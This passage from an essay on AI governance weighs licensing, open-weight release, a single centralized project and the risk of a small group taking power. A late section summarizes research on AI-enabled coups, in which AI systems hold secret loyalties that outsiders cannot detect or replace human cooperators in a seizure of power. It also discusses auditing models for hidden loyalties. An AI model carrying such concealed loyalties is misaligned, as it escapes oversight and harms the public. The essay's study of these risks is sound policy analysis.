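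The cost of complying supports the other fear. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for audits that would ruin a start-up, and Desai warns against assurance so expensive that smaller firms can't take part. But rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power or capability would fall first on the largest labs, and a small developer's cheap model might never come near the threshold. The rules are therefore more likely to protect incumbents if the threshold stays fixed while the technology gets cheaper.

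Amodei's plan would let an agency halt Anthropic's own training runs, which is an odd request from a company that only wants weak rules. Anthropic may still expect to pass tests that its rivals would fail. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have been received coldly outside the company. His motives matter less than whether Anthropic could steer the agency once it existed. Whether the person proposing an agency is self-interested or altruistic, it could work well or end up controlled by its largest applicants.

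The case for safety also has merit. Once a lab releases a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so a check after release may come too late. One careless lab could endanger people who never used its products, and only a body with authority over all labs could stop it. Amodei argues that the risk depends heavily on what safeguards developers build and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. His plan also covers internal models, because thieves could steal an unreleased model.

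None of this shows how many attacks a licence would prevent. Developers in other countries might not need one, and a dangerous model could pass a bad test. The evidence for capture has a similar weakness, since it mostly shows motives and opportunities.

### Licensing in banking, medicine and nuclear power

Older licensing regimes provide some measurements. The best study of regulators' discretion is probably *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014), which covers American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns to examine. The law fixed the rotation in advance, so a bank couldn't wait for a lenient examiner. Both groups applied the same rules to the same banks, but federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often.

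That is evidence about how much power examiners have, as well as how they use it. If a rating depends so much on the examiner, the published criteria leave examiners a lot of discretion. Amodei's evaluators would have access like that of bank supervisors, so the same problem might arise in AI. The study also linked the state supervisors' leniency to more bank failures. Officials can favour an industry for reasons other than personal gain. The study found no support for the theory that the state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources may have played some part.

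There is good evidence on refusals for medicines. Sacks and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial*, examined 302 applications for new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on the first attempt and eventually approved 73.5 per cent. The 71 drugs that needed more than one attempt took a median of 435 extra days to win approval. In some cases the companies hadn't settled on the right dose, or had measured something that didn't matter much to patients.

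A licensing authority for AI that behaved like this would be very different from the one that approved all forty applicants. But we can't tell from the refusal rate whether it would dominate developers more. The delays do show what an applicant stands to lose. A drug is usually still useful after 435 days, but a frontier model might be obsolete by then, so an appeal would have to succeed much sooner to help an AI developer.

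Bien and Prasad (2016), in *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers*, traced a small group of reviewers of cancer and blood drugs and found that more than half of those who had left the agency went on to work for or advise drug companies. The study didn't test whether these reviewers had favored their future employers, but it shows an opportunity for influence, which is a reason to require a waiting period between regulating AI labs and working for them.

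Appeals are harder to study because people may be afraid to make them. Hill (2015), in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong*, found that American banks seldom formally appealed their examiners' decisions. Perhaps the examiners were usually right, or perhaps the banks didn't want to annoy people who would be back the following year. The second explanation would worry a republican, because it would mean that banks still deferred to their examiners despite having a right to appeal. A low number of appeals against an AI authority would be just as ambiguous, unless researchers also asked developers in confidence why they hadn't appealed.

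The history of US nuclear regulation is a warning for a government that wants to build frontier AI and also decide whether its own models are safe. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety. Critics thought it was too close to the industry, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new commission has sometimes turned applicants down, as in 2022, when it denied the start-up Oklo a licence for a small reactor because the company hadn't supplied enough information, but left it free to apply again. One refusal is little evidence of how the Commission generally behaves.

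All of these regimes have had decades to develop courts, precedents and professional norms. An AI authority would start without them, and the technology it regulated would change faster. The evidence doesn't support the claim that licensing bodies inevitably serve the largest companies, or that clear rules alone will stop officials from using their discretion unpredictably.

### Open-weight models

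Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't depend on its developer's goodwill to keep using it. The developer can't close her account, secretly make the answers worse or withdraw the model at a government's request. This makes her less subject to domination. If she also owns a computer that can run the model, she has about as much independence as anyone can have in frontier AI.

Most people don't own such a computer, so they would have to rent one, probably from one of the few companies that control most of the capacity. They could still switch companies more easily than a customer who depends on a closed model. They would also depend on someone to release the next model. A developer could give away an excellent one this year, wait until thousands of businesses had built products on it, and then stop. The businesses would keep what they had but have no say over whether they could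 keep up with competitors.

Stead and Hobbs describe another possibility, in which a developer makes its AI widely available but captures nearly all the economic benefit because of how the market works. Even if everyone has a copy, a company with the data centres, the customers and the best engineers still has more power than the rest.

The main argument against open models is that anyone can misuse them. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

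This report is about harm done, but it is also evidence about power. A criminal who can break into a clinic's computers at will, with little risk of arrest, has uncontrolled power over the clinic even when he is attacking someone else. If ordinary precautions would keep him out, he has less power over people who can afford them. Open models may therefore shift some domination from companies with many customers to criminals, whose many victims may be the people with the least money for security.

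The report doesn't show how much of the rise was due to open models. Some attackers used stolen or resold access to closed ones, and a licensing law might not have stopped them. The same models can also help defenders find weaknesses. Attack counts alone can't measure the effect on domination, so researchers would have to find out how many people were exposed to attackers they couldn't keep out, before and after a particular open release.

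Open release is also hard to reverse because no one can retrieve a model that people have copied around the world, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad licensing law. Someone unsure about both licensing and open release could reasonably want to delay the release of an unusually dangerous model without giving anyone permanent power over open models in general.

### A single public or international project

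A government could take over frontier development, or several could share it. Supporters hope that a single project would end the race between labs, so its staff could stop when something went wrong. But there would be no competitor for anyone else to turn to, so only the checks on the people running the project would limit their power.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards for a centralized project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, especially about training new models or giving systems wider permissions. The project would have to halt if the risk passed a defined threshold, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Staff would need to make a positive case for safety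 before moving to the next stage. The project would also have internal auditors, a formal way to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

These are good ways to keep a project's managers from taking reckless risks, but they would do less to keep the project as a whole from dominating everyone else. A board of AI experts could judge well whether a model was safe to train and still not care whether the public got fair access to it. On Lovett's early account, the board's binding rules would reduce domination no matter who wrote them. On Pettit's account, people outside the project would also need some control over the board, perhaps through elected members or a court that could order the project to share what it had built.

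The power to pause is also a limited check, because it can stop the project from training a dangerous system but not from using one it already has. For example, a protocol about the next training run wouldn't protect journalists if the president ordered the project's existing models to monitor them.

An international project would add further checks, because each government would have a reason to watch the others. One kind of proposal would go further by having the United States and China lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and tracked AI chips, while people kept access to existing systems. Governments outside the leading pair might have little influence over the limits. Individuals would have even less, and they could no longer escape the limits by moving abroad. Today, a researcher barred from publishing dangerous work in one country might be able to publish it in another,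 which is bad for safety but limits any one government's power over her.

The history of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that a project should at least not regulate itself. It doesn't show whether separate regulators could control a project whose technology made it more powerful than they were.

### How a small group could take over

The chance of a takeover strongly affected the totals in the worked example. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a takeover might happen. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader might no longer need them. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties that outsiders can't detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most useful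 capabilities.

Stead and Hobbs define a broader category, extreme AI-driven power concentration, in which one actor or a small group gains power through AI, uses it to severely disempower most people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company might entrench itself because a society depends on its systems, or a ruler might do so because automated soldiers never change sides.

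Both works rely on mechanisms and historical examples. Neither measures how often such attempts succeed, which nobody could do yet because there have been no AI-enabled takeovers to count. The works also aren't fully independent, since Hadshar commented on earlier versions of Stead and Hobbs's work. An analyst can still use the arguments in both works to ask whether each arrangement makes a particular step easier.

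The analyst shouldn't treat Stead and Hobbs's definition as a definition of domination. It requires someone to use power to disempower people, so it leaves out a company that could disempower everyone but has chosen not to. A republican theorist would say that such a company already dominates them. It also leaves out a lab's ordinary power over ten thousand customers, because it covers only harm to a majority. An estimate based on the definition could supply the chance of a takeover, but she would need to score present domination separately.

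The four arrangements differ most clearly in the danger of exclusive access. That danger would be greatest with a single project and smaller with several competing labs. A licensing law that left only three labs in business would increase it, while one that required labs to give outside researchers access might reduce it. Open models would also reduce it, unless the labs kept their best systems for themselves, in which case the released models would give people little protection against whoever controlled the better ones.

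A licensing authority could require outside experts to check a lab's models for secret loyalties before the lab sold them to the army. Auditors whom a lab hired voluntarily could run the same checks, but the lab could leave them out of the contract. Anyone can examine an open model, though even a careful examiner might miss a well-hidden loyalty. In a single project, the people who had planted a loyalty might also be in charge of the search for it.

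### Quantities nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how the chance of a takeover differs among the four arrangements. No study is precise enough to show whether a real law would bring that chance below a break-even value like the 3.1 per cent in the worked example. Forecasters could give only informed guesses. An analyst should try a range of values and see whether her ranking of the arrangements changes. If a small change in the values reverses the ranking, she can't claim to know which arrangement is better.

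It should be easier to find out what customers would lose by leaving a lab. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June was a kind of natural experiment. Researchers could ask its customers whether they found a replacement, how quickly they found it, and how much work they lost. They could also ask what would have happened if every lab had withdrawn its models on the same day. The labs know how many accounts they close, how often they give reasons, and how many closures they reverse, but outsiders would need the same figures from each lab to compare the labs' power.

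The strength of a check on officials is harder to observe, because it depends on what would happen if they turned hostile. A researcher could look for cases in which officials tried to punish a company without good grounds, and count how often a court stopped them in time. That count would miss companies that gave in without going to court.

There are no reliable figures for how many people open models have exposed to attackers, or for how many have escaped dependence on a lab by using one. Both numbers matter because open release increases the first kind of private domination while reducing the second. They also involve different people. The same release might make a software company in Berlin independent of a lab and leave a village clinic unable to keep criminals out of its records, so adding the two numbers together would require a judgement about how much each party had at stake.
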